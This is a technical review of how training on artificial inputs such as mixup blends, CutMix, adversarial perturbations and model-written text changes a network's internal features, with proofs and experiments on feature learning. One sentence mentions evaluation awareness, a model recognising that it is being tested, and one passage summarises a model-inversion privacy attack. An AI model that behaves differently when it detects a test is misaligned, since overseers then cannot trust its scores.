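# How training on synthetic off-manifold inputs changes a model's internal features

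## What off-manifold training inputs are and how changes inside a model are measured

Developers often train machine-learning models on inputs that the models will never receive in use. They may train an image classifier on blends of two photographs, or on photographs whose pixels an algorithm has changed slightly to cause errors. They may train a language model on strings of brackets generated by a short program, or on textbook chapters written by another language model. They do this because it often improves accuracy or helps them get more out of limited real data. But the training also changes what the model represents internally, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the model, inspect it or trust its test scores.

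An input is *off-manifold* when it lies outside the *data manifold*, the small region of input space that contains the inputs a model receives in use. The idea comes from work on images, where it is easiest to see.

### The data manifold

A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so it is also a single point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. Now take two photographs, say a dog on a lawn and a parked car, and average them pixel by pixel. The result is a pair of half-transparent ghosts. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) uses this fact, that the average of two natural images is not a natural image, to show that the set of natural images is curved. A globe gives the right picture: the straight line between two cities runs underground, and the midpoint between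 two photographs likewise misses the surface on which photographs lie. (A reflection in a shop window comes fairly close to a natural average, so the boundary is not perfectly sharp.)

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how small the region is by estimating its dimension from counts of neighbouring points. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance on a line, and quadruples it on a flat sheet. The dimension can therefore be calculated from how fast the count grows. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the estimate was between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they made artificial dog pictures with an image generator in which only ten input numbers could vary, and the estimate settled near ten.

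They also acknowledge that the manifold idea is controversial. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that several disconnected pieces of differing dimension describe common image datasets better than one continuous surface does. "The manifold" is therefore shorthand for these pieces, and there may be no path through natural images from the dog to the car.

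Rare inputs and inputs from a shifted distribution often go by the same name. A photograph of a zebra in a supermarket is rare but possible, so it lies on the manifold, in a thinly populated part. If a hospital trains a classifier on scans from one machine and then uses it on scans from another, the new scans are real but follow a different distribution. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P_{train}(X) \neq P_{test}(X)$, while the relation of label to input, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. In a *semantic shift*, that relation changes too.

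Those definitions compare two whole distributions, whereas lying off the manifold is a property of a single input. A training set of blended photographs counts as covariate shift relative to ordinary photographs, and so does the new scanner. The two call for different remedies, because the hospital can collect more scans, but taking more photographs won't produce the average of the dog and the car.

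### Why the idea fits text less well

Text can't be averaged the way pixels can, because a sentence is a sequence of *tokens*, words or word fragments from a fixed list, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "treaty". Language models turn each token into a vector, its *embedding*. These vectors can be averaged, but the embeddings do not seem to form a smooth surface.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings lie on a manifold by counting how many other tokens fall within a given radius of each token. On a smooth surface, the logarithm of that count should rise with the logarithm of the radius along straight segments whose slopes give the dimension. They looked for changes of slope that a manifold would not allow. All four open models they tested (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B) failed at some tokens,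 many of them word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. The test covers the vocabulary without context, but Robinson and colleagues also argue mathematically that longer contexts do not reliably remove the irregularities.

So for text, somebody has to judge by other means whether a passage is "unlike deployment", and the available means disagree.

Likelihood is the most obvious one. *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so surprising prose scores higher than predictable prose. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) asked a small language model to rephrase web documents. The rephrasings had lower perplexity than the human originals, so by likelihood alone they look more typical than real documents. Their perplexity also varied less, and they lacked the long tail of odd and difficult text. Unlike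 the dog-and-car image, which is far from any photograph, the rephrasings are artificial because they cluster too closely around typical text.

Likelihood also detects some kinds of differences better than others. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared it with a method based on a classifier's confidence, using 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was better than the confidence-based method at detecting changes of background, such as genre, but worse at detecting changes of meaning.

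Style is another way to identify synthetic text. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT adapts to the genre when asked for an encyclopedia entry or a college essay, but remains distinguishable from human writers, partly because it favors nouns over verbs. The simplest criterion is source. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) count text as synthetic if an existing model or an automated pipeline generated it, regardless of how it reads. Source is easy to record, but knowing it reveals little about how far the text is from anything a user would type.

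Human text can also differ from what a model sees in deployment. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, used GPT-4o to label 10,000 web documents and found that under 2.7% were conversational, although people mostly use language models through chat. A synthetic question-and-answer page may resemble real use more closely than the human blog post it was generated from.

### Four families of artificial input

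**Mixup and its variants.** Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two randomly chosen training images, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, written as lists with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the input might be 70% dog image and 30% car image, and the training target would be "0.7 dog, 0.3 car". The number $\alpha$ sets how strong the blending is. At $\alpha = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, $\lambda$ concentrates near 0 and 1, and the method approaches ordinary training. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got their improvements with $\alpha$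 between 0.1 and 0.4, where most blends are largely one picture. They also report that blending only images of the same class did not bring the same gains, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the least natural combinations, those that mix classes.

A blend is not always off-manifold. It can land on or near a real example that has a different label, which makes the training target wrong. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem as "manifold intrusion" and describes methods that adjust the mixing weights to avoid it. It also covers mixup for text, where developers blend embeddings of words or whole sentences.

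CutMix replaces the blending with cutting and pasting. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, complained that mixup images are locally ambiguous and unnatural, and defined

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

where $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the share of the picture that comes from image $A$. The pasted rectangle has width $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and height $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ in an image of size $W \times H$, so its area matches the label weight. Every pixel in the result is a real pixel from a real photograph, and most small patches look normal. Only the seam and the overall scene are wrong.

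*FMix* (Harris, Marcu and colleagues, 2020) replaces CutMix's rectangle with irregular blobs, made by thresholding a smooth random pattern. The paper also has one of the more direct measurements of how blending (mixup) and masking (CutMix) differ. Harris and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it, and estimated how much information the code carried about ordinary test images. The estimate was about 78 after normal training, 70 after mixup and 83 after CutMix, so mixup, unlike CutMix, made the networks discard detail. Harris and colleagues do not expect an autoencoder's codes to correspond directly to a classifier's features.

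**Adversarial training.** Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

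For each image $x$ with label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the inner step searches an allowed set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. Usually $S$ limits how much any one pixel can change, $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, keeping the original label.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so an algorithm called *projected gradient descent* approximates the solution. It starts at a random point in the allowed set and repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in whichever direction increases the loss, returning the result to the allowed set if a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times around individual images and kept reaching similar loss values, which they take as evidence that the approximation is good enough to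 train on.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that adversarial perturbations usually push images off the data manifold. They generated a dataset with a known manifold, consisting of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, scaled and rotated. For each adversarial image, they searched for the nearest image the generator could produce. It was almost always the original letter, which means the perturbation had pushed the image almost straight off the manifold. They found the same on handwritten characters, using a cruder estimate of the manifold.

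But Stutz and colleagues could also make adversarial images that stay on the manifold, by perturbing the generator's settings instead of the pixels. The changes look like meaningful edits, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail. Adversarial training is usually off-manifold because the search isn't restricted to the manifold, and moving off it is the easiest way to fool the network.

**Procedurally generated data** comes from a program or formal rule and has no natural source. For *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made 100,000 images by rendering ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with a hundred versions of each combination. This method is useful because the experimenter knows every property of every image and decides which properties predict the label. For language models, the data may be strings of correctly nested brackets or symbols that follow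 an invented grammar. Some developers use such data for *pre-pretraining*, a training phase before ordinary pretraining on natural text.

**Synthetic corpora.** A synthetic corpus is a body of training text written by a language model. Kang and colleagues compare two ways to produce one. In rephrasing, a model rewrites existing web pages, either as clean encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. In the textbook approach, a model writes a chapter from a few topic keywords, using what it learned in training. Unlike a textbook chapter, a rephrased page is meant to stay faithful to a human source, though it may not. When Yu and Xiong prompted a small model to turn web documents into exercises and summaries without special training, a separate checking model classified only 34.8% of the outputs as faithful to the source. Training the generator for faithfulness raised that to 96.1%.

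### Features, circuits and the tools that look for them

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in those activations. The further the activations point in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A *circuit* is a set of connected model components that together carry out one computation. In a language model, for example, one component may find an earlier occurrence of the current word, and another may copy the word that followed it.

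In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere, which makes them harder to read individually. For example, a two-dimensional layer can store three features as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other arrows gives −0.5 instead of 0. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Blended images plausibly make it worse, since they present the contents of two pictures together.

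A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a single linear layer, trained to read a property from a model's activations. The experimenter freezes the model, runs labelled inputs through it and fits the probe to the activations at some depth. Hermann and Lampinen used probes to recover shape, texture and colour. In one of their experiments, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A probe on an image network with random, untrained weights could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that training created a feature or that the model uses it. A linear probe can also miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly.

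A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) works without labels. It rewrites activations as a few active units from a large dictionary, each meant to be one feature:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

The SAE maps the activations $a$ to a list $f$, which gives the strength of each dictionary unit. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, which turns those units off. Each column of $W_d$ is one unit's direction. Training lowers the sum of the reconstruction error $\|a-\hat{a}\|^2$ and a penalty on the total of $f$, and the penalty keeps most units off. An SAE can miss features that were rare in its training data, and an analysis of its units leaves out anything it fails to reconstruct. An SAE fitted on natural inputs may therefore have no unit for something the model learned from artificial ones.

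To find circuits, researchers switch off a component, or replace its activations with those from another input, and see how the output changes. This method can miss components that take over only when the usual ones fail, and it covers only the inputs the researchers tried.

### Three questions and a matched control

Do features learned from artificial inputs transfer to natural ones? Do interpretability results on models trained on artificial inputs hold for other models? Do test scores measure what they appear to measure?

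Higher accuracy on the original task does not guarantee better transfer to other tasks. Yun and colleagues found that mixup raised a network's ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 77.4%, but when they reused the network for object detection, it scored 73.9, against 75.6 for the ordinary network. The interpretability question arises because researchers often test their tools on small networks trained on generated data, or on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. A tool might succeed on these models because the artificial training left unusually tidy traces. Test scores can also mislead, because the test may share the training data's distortion or the model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

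Looking at one model can't answer these questions. Suppose an SAE reveals strange, overlapping features in a network trained with mixup. Mixup may have caused them, but every network of that size may have them, or that SAE may produce them for any network. Separating these explanations requires a matched control, which is a second model with the same architecture, training procedure and amount of data, trained on natural inputs and examined with the same tools. Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale by training two identical networks, one with mixup and one without, and comparing their predictions at the same points between training images. Hermann and Lampinen included an untrained network in their comparison and found that training strengthens some features and partly suppresses others.

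It is less clear what "matched" should mean for synthetic text. Kang and colleagues use unfiltered web text as the natural baseline and keep model size and the number of training tokens equal. This controls for quantity, but rephrasing also cleans up the text, so a gain might come mostly from the cleaning rather than from a model having written the text.

The conclusion can change when the control is matched on source material instead. In one experiment in *BeyondWeb*, every model trained on 20 billion tokens. Two passes over 10 billion tokens of web text gave an average of 45.5% across 14 benchmarks. Replacing the second pass with continuations written by a language model raised the average to 46.2%, the same as training on 20 billion tokens of fresh web text. The synthetic data therefore improved the average by 0.7 points over repeated text but not over fresh text. *BeyondWeb* acknowledges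 that the comparison with repeated text is also imperfect, because the model that wrote the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could have added knowledge that was missing from the control's training data.

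## Mathematical analyses of training on mixed and perturbed inputs

Matched controls are easy to set up in a mathematical analysis. Mathematicians can keep the network and dataset fixed, change only the training inputs, and work out exactly how the results of training differ. But they can prove little unless the network is small and the data simple. Most of the proofs concern mixup, and the oldest concern about mixup is that a blended input may fall at a point that already has a label.

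### When a blend lands on a real example

*MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) introduced the term *manifold intrusion* for collisions between a mixed input and a real example with a different label. In the paper's example, an even blend of a handwritten "1" and "5" can look like an "8". Mixup labels this blend "half 1, half 5", but the training set also contains real 8s labeled "8". No function can assign both labels to the same picture, so the model cannot fit all its training data.

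Guo and colleagues treat the true label as undefined away from the manifold, so mixup's labels don't contradict any true label there. Mixup there only requires the model's output to change linearly between two examples, which constrains a model that would otherwise be too flexible. On this account, the harmless blends are the ones that stay off the manifold.

Three points on a line are enough to show the problem. Put training examples at 0, 1 and 2, with labels A, B and A. Draw two at random, with replacement, and blend them. There are nine equally likely ordered pairs, and only two kinds of pair can produce a blend at a position $x$ just below 1:

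- 0 with 1 (two of the nine pairs). The blend falls between 0 and 1, and its label is $x$ parts B and $1-x$ parts A.
- 0 with 2 (two of the nine pairs). The blend falls anywhere between 0 and 2, and its label is entirely A.

If the mixing weight is uniform, blends of 0 and 1 have density 1 along the line. Blends of 0 and 2 spread over twice the distance, so their density is ½. The total label weight at $x$ is

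$$\text{A}: \tfrac{2}{9}(1-x) + \tfrac{2}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{B}: \tfrac{2}{9}\,x .$$

As $x$ approaches 1, these tend to 1/9 and 2/9. One third of the label weight is then A and two thirds is B, so a classifier that predicts the majority label still classifies point 1 correctly.

Now draw the weight from Beta(2,2), whose density $6\lambda(1-\lambda)$ favours even blends. A blend of 0 and 1 that lands close to 1 needs very uneven weights, which have become rare. A blend of 0 and 2 that lands close to 1 needs even weights, which have become the most common. The label weights are

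$$\text{A}: \tfrac{2}{9}\Big[6x(1-x)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}x(2-x)\Big], \qquad \text{B}: \tfrac{2}{9}\cdot 6x^2(1-x).$$

As $x$ approaches 1, A tends to 1/6 and B to zero.

| Position of the blend | A's share, uniform weights | A's share, Beta(2,2) weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 47% | 54% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 37% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 34% | 93% |
| approaching 1 | 33% | 100% |

A continuous classifier that fits these blends has to answer A at point 1 as well, although the real example there is a B.

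The pair (1,1) complicates the analysis. It comes up in one draw out of nine and puts a pure B exactly at 1. A discontinuous classifier could answer B at that single position and A on both sides, but networks are continuous, so the outcome depends on how smooth the classifier is. If a classifier averages all the label weight within a fixed distance of each point, then under Beta(2,2) that distance has to exceed about 0.63 before A outweighs B at point 1. That is a lot of smoothing for examples that are only 1 apart. If the training procedure leaves out self-pairs, any continuous fit misclassifies point 1.

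Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* that, for the same three points and any averaging distance, some Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) makes the averaging classifier misclassify point 1. As $\alpha$ grows, nearly all blends weight their two points about equally, so blends of 0 and 2 gather near 1, while blends of 1 with 0 or 2 gather near 0.5 and 1.5. Near point 1, this leaves 2/9 of all draws for A and only 1/9 for B, which come from blending point 1 with itself.

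Chidambaram and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on the three points. At point 1, it gave A a probability of 0.156 with $\alpha = 1$, 0.603 with $\alpha = 32$ and 0.650 with $\alpha = 128$, close to the two thirds expected from the 2-to-1 ratio. An $\alpha$ of 32 is far larger than the 0.1 to 0.4 that worked on ImageNet, but they could construct similar datasets on which $\alpha = 1$ is enough to cause errors.

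### Does it happen with real data?

The same paper gives conditions under which mixup does minimise the original risk, meaning the loss on the unblended examples. If the dataset is finite and the classifier may be discontinuous, mixup always minimises this risk, because a blend of two different points has zero probability of landing exactly on any given point. For a classifier that is continuous at the training examples, Chidambaram and colleagues also require that no training example lie on the straight line between an example of another class and any other training example. Point 1 violates this condition because it lies between 0 and 2.

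Photographs have so many dimensions that such alignments should be rare. To check, they trained an image network, ResNet-18, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They set $\alpha$ to 1024, so that almost every blend weighted its two images about equally. Accuracy on the original training images stayed within 1% of that from ordinary training. In a sample of blends, the smallest pixel distance between a blend and an image of a third class was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100, which is large enough for a network to fit both. These results cast doubt on Guo and colleagues' view that intrusion was the reason mixup with a badly chosen $\alpha$ lowered accuracy on a reduced CIFAR-100.

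*Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) reports a similar result, though it measures distance in a network's internal space instead of in pixels. On CIFAR-100, the average squared distance from a blend to the nearest real example of an uninvolved class was between 0.45 and 0.47 for all five mixup methods compared. The paper suggests this is because real data fill so little of the space that blends nearly always fall into the gaps between classes.

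Collisions seem to be a bigger problem in other kinds of data. *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) used 38 datasets from the OpenML repository to compare mixup with a version that discards intruding blends, and found that discarding them improved accuracy on various datasets. Many OpenML datasets have only a few dozen columns, which probably makes collisions much more likely than among photographs.

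For text, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *inversedMixup*, trained an adaptor that lets a language model turn a blended sentence embedding back into a sentence, so the blends can be inspected directly. Blends of two classes often came back as sentences that belonged to neither, so the mixed label was wrong. Having the language model relabel each sentence reduced the problem. Some of these mismatches may come from the decoder, though, since a language model will write a fluent sentence for almost any vector it receives.

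### Why mixup can teach rare features

Fitting the training labels is only part of the story, because two networks can fit the same labels using different features. Chidambaram and colleagues saw this on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons. The ordinary network separated them almost entirely by horizontal position and ignored their curvature, while the mixup network learned a curved boundary. (For linear models on high-dimensional random data, they proved that the two methods very probably reach the same classifier.)

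Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, offer a more detailed account. Imagine a classifier for cows, trained on photographs in which most cows are brown and a few are black. Flipping or rotating a brown cow never produces a black one, so ordinary augmentation doesn't help. In their mathematical version, there are two classes, and each example is a list of patches:

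- One patch contains a feature of the example's class. With probability $1-\rho$ it is the common feature (brown cow), and with the small probability $\rho$ it is the rare one (black cow).
- A few patches contain faint copies of common features, possibly those of the wrong class.
- The remaining patches are random noise, different in every example.

The network has two layers and uses a quadratic activation function. For each class $k$, it adds up $\langle w_{k,r}, x^{(p)}\rangle^2$ over all neurons $r$ and patches $p$, where $w_{k,r}$ is a neuron's weight vector and $x^{(p)}$ is a patch. A feature counts as learned when some neuron's weight vector has a large component in the feature's direction.

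With squared activations, early learning resembles compound interest, with a different rate for each direction. The common feature appears in almost every example of its class, so it grows fastest. The rare feature grows at a rate proportional to $\rho$, which Zou and colleagues set at about $n^{-3/4}$ for $n$ training examples. The network can also memorise the noise in a single example, at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the rates are 1 for the common feature, 0.01 for noise and 0.001 for the rare feature.

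In ordinary training, the model learns to recognise brown cows first. It then fits the few black-cow photographs by memorising their noise, before it has learned anything about black cows. The training loss is then low, so the model learns little more. A new black-cow photograph contains different noise, so the prediction depends on the photograph's faint copies of common features, which give the wrong answer about half the time. Zou and colleagues prove that the test error is at least $\rho/2.01$.

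Mixup changes this by putting both features in the same patch. When it blends a brown cow with a black cow, some patches become $\lambda v + (1-\lambda)v'$, where $v$ is the common feature and $v'$ the rare one. A neuron that already responds to $v$ also responds to this patch, so the gradient step moves its weights towards the whole patch, including $v'$. The response to the rare feature therefore grows along with the response to the common one, instead of growing slowly on its own from almost nothing. By the end of the early phase, the neuron's response to $v'$ is roughly $\rho$ times its response to $v$. This is small but exceeds the response to the faint copies, whose strength is only about $1/n$ (0.001 against 0.0001 in the example). The test error falls almost to zero.

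Blends across classes contribute little to this because their effects on the rare feature nearly cancel early in training. For example, a blend of 70% common cow and 30% rare horse is offset by one with the percentages swapped. In the proof, the benefit therefore comes from blends within a class. But in the original mixup experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that blending only within classes did not bring the same gains, so this mechanism is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

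There is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that mixup works by making the network behave linearly between examples. On CIFAR-10, Zou and colleagues drew the mixing weights for images and labels independently, so an image that was 70% dog might be labeled 90% dog. The gain over ordinary training was about as large as when the weights matched.

CutMix seems to do even better on rare features in this kind of model. In a simulation from *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) with features at frequencies of 80%, 15% and 5%, ordinary training learned only the 80% features. Cutout, which blanks out part of an input without pasting anything in, also learned the 15% features, and CutMix learned all three almost evenly. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) gives a related proof that mixup strengthens the features specific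 to each class, for any number of classes.

### When mixup picks the wrong feature

Mixup can make a linear classifier rely on the feature that separates the classes less well. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, analysed linear classifiers on data with two useful features. One hardly varies within a class, like a fixed background. The other varies a lot but separates the classes better, like the object in an image. They proved that ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, puts at least half of the squared weight on the object. Mixup puts almost all of it on the background, and the weight left on the object shrinks to zero as the background becomes more uniform. The Mixup result holds for any symmetric mixing distribution that sometimes mixes the inputs.

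The blended label causes this. When the target is "certainly a cow", a more confident output always lowers the loss at least slightly, so the model can respond more strongly to some cows than to others without harm. A target of "0.7 cow" has one best output, and the loss rises on either side of it. Mixup therefore penalises variation in the output, and the easiest way to avoid that variation is to rely on features that look the same from one cow to the next.

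To test this, Chidambaram and Ge changed one colour value in the top-left pixel of each training image so that it identified the class, and left the test images unchanged. Classifiers trained with mixup relied on the pixel and did badly on the test images at all 20 values of $\alpha$ tested. Classifiers trained with weight decay and no mixup had much lower test error. The pattern was the same for a two-layer network trained on digits whose faint background colour matched the class in training but not in the test. However, these experiments included $\alpha = 0$, which is ordinary training without weight decay, and that also failed. So weight decay accounts for at least part of the difference.

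This doesn't contradict the cow result because, as Chidambaram and Ge point out, the common and rare features in the model of Zou and colleagues each look the same every time they appear. Taken together, the proofs suggest that mixup favours features with a constant appearance, which could be genuine but neglected signs of the class or could be watermarks.

### Why the benefit comes early

Zou and colleagues attribute mixup's benefit to the first phase of training, when the network's outputs are still small and learning the common feature also strengthens the rare one. Switching mixup off after this phase preserves the rare feature, because ordinary training never weakens it in their model. In a simulation with 300 examples, switching off halfway through 20,000 steps left the rare feature intact and strengthened the common one. On CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, ResNet-18 did substantially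 better when they stopped mixup at epoch 125 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) than when they kept it to the end. With cropping, flipping and weight decay added, stopping at epoch 150 beat full mixup on all four networks they tried, with the largest gains on the two simpler networks.

Training with mixup for too long can reduce test accuracy. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs. The mixup network's test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, even though its training loss was still decreasing. The network trained without mixup showed no such decline. The decline started earlier with smaller datasets and later with cropping and flipping.

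Liu and colleagues attribute this to label noise. Suppose every possible input has a true probability for each class. Mixup labels a blend of two inputs with the weighted average of their probabilities, but the true probabilities rarely change linearly between the inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong label is at least half the largest gap between the assigned and true probabilities. Manifold intrusion is the extreme case, where the blend belongs to a third class.

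They then show how such noise produces a U-shaped error curve, using regression on fixed random features. In a simplified form, their upper limit on the excess error after training time $t$ is

$$a\,e^{-2ct} + b\,(1-e^{-ct})^2 ,$$

where $a$ reflects the distance from the starting weights to the correct ones, $b$ reflects the noise and $c$ is the speed of learning. The first term shrinks as the model picks up the real pattern. The second grows as it fits the noise. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 and then climbs back to 1. The loss function has, in effect, a wrong answer at its minimum, and the model does best by passing near the right answer on the way there and stopping.

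A small simulated regression supported this. Only mixup produced the U shape, and the rise came sooner when every blend was even, the noisiest setting. Mixup still beat ordinary training in this test. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, switching from mixup to ordinary training at the right moment avoided the decline. Switching too early lost the benefit of mixup, and if the switch came too late, the network had already memorised the noise.

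The argument assumes that every blend has a true label, but Guo and colleagues hold that off-manifold inputs have none. It is hard to say what the correct label for a half-dog, half-car image would be. The experiments support the idea that something in the blended labels does damage late in training, but calling it "noise" assumes that a correct label exists.

### Perturbed inputs and the direction of sensitivity

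Adversarial training perturbs the image but keeps its label, so the network isn't trained to split its prediction between classes. In theory, it mainly affects which input changes the network responds to. The *input gradient* lists how much a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and researchers often display it as a picture to see what the network is using. This picture tends to look like static for ordinary classifiers but often resembles the object for adversarially trained ones.

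Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the difference by splitting any small perturbation $u$ into a part that runs along the data manifold and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. A model $f$ has relative off-manifold robustness of degree $r$ at an image $x$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \le r .$$

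In words, the off-manifold part of random noise accounts for at most a fraction $r$ of the disturbance to the output.

They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to the input gradient lying close to the manifold. For a tiny perturbation, the change in output is the gradient multiplied by the perturbation. Averaged over random noise, the squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so the fraction above is the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part divided by the squared length of the whole gradient. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 1 perpendicular to it, the fraction is 1/10. A gradient pointing in a random direction would give a fraction close to 1, because the manifold of photographs has a few dozen dimensions in a space of many thousands.

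It is less obvious why adversarial training should reduce sensitivity more off the manifold than along it, since it limits sensitivity in every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the need for accuracy. To tell cats from dogs, a network must respond to some changes along the manifold. Real training images never vary off the manifold, so the network can lose sensitivity there without losing accuracy. The argument is exact for linear models trained with weight decay. Their learned weights are a combination of the training examples, so if the data lie in a flat subspace, the weights have no component outside it.

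They also prove that the gradients of the best possible (*Bayes-optimal*) classifier, which assigns each class its true probability, lie on a narrower "signal manifold". This manifold leaves out parts of the image that carry no information about the label, such as an irrelevant background.

In the experiments, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, including adversarial training, at many strengths. An autoencoder supplied an estimate of the manifold's directions, and they measured how far noise along and across those directions moved the output. They also compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned what images of each class look like. As the strength of the training rose, they found three regimes:

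- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate but, at the lowest strengths, more sensitive off the manifold than along it. Its gradients look like static.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity off the manifold has dropped below sensitivity along it, which has barely changed. The network is still accurate, and its gradients resemble the diffusion model's most closely.
- **Excessive robustness.** Sensitivity along the manifold falls too. Accuracy drops steeply with it, and the gradients become less recognisable again.

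A separate test put an irrelevant letter "A" beside each handwritten digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger.

A clear gradient picture is therefore partly a product of the training method. It may well show what the robust network uses, but it is weak evidence about an ordinary network trained on the same photographs. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) also raises a possible privacy risk. The hypothesis is that private training images are easier to reconstruct from a classifier whose gradients lie closer to the manifold, and the paper tests this by training networks directly for that alignment. The findings led to an attack that improves the alignment by averaging gradients over altered copies of an image.

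The off-manifold part of adversarial training can be harmful. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) uses a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Without a constraint, the adversarial images drifted far from their class's manifold, and robustness on the rare classes suffered. Penalizing this drift improved robustness overall and on the rare classes, but strengthening the penalty beyond a moderate level added little.

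### What the assumptions leave out

The proof about rare features requires the number of dimensions to grow faster than the sixth power of the number of training examples. If this is read as an exact threshold, colour images of 224 by 224 pixels don't have enough dimensions for a training set of even eight. The simulation by Zou and colleagues still showed the effect with 300 examples and only 2,000 dimensions, so the effect probably depends on this condition less than the proof does. The proof's other simplifications are more serious limitations. It assumes a two-layer network, a single full-strength feature in each example, and features that are all at right angles to one another. Superposition can't occur in that setting, so the proof doesn't show whether mixup makes features interfere more. Experiments on small networks with known features could test this.

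The over-training proof reveals even less about internal features, because the regression model's features are fixed and only the weights on top of them change. It shows how a noisy target can degrade those weights. The decline in real networks might also involve changes in the features, which researchers would have to measure inside trained image classifiers. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the classifier that minimises the mixup loss but don't establish whether gradient descent finds it, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that good mixup training stops well short of that minimum. Chidambaram and Ge prove their feature result only for linear models. For other networks they prove that mixup penalises variable outputs, but this doesn't determine which features a network will use.

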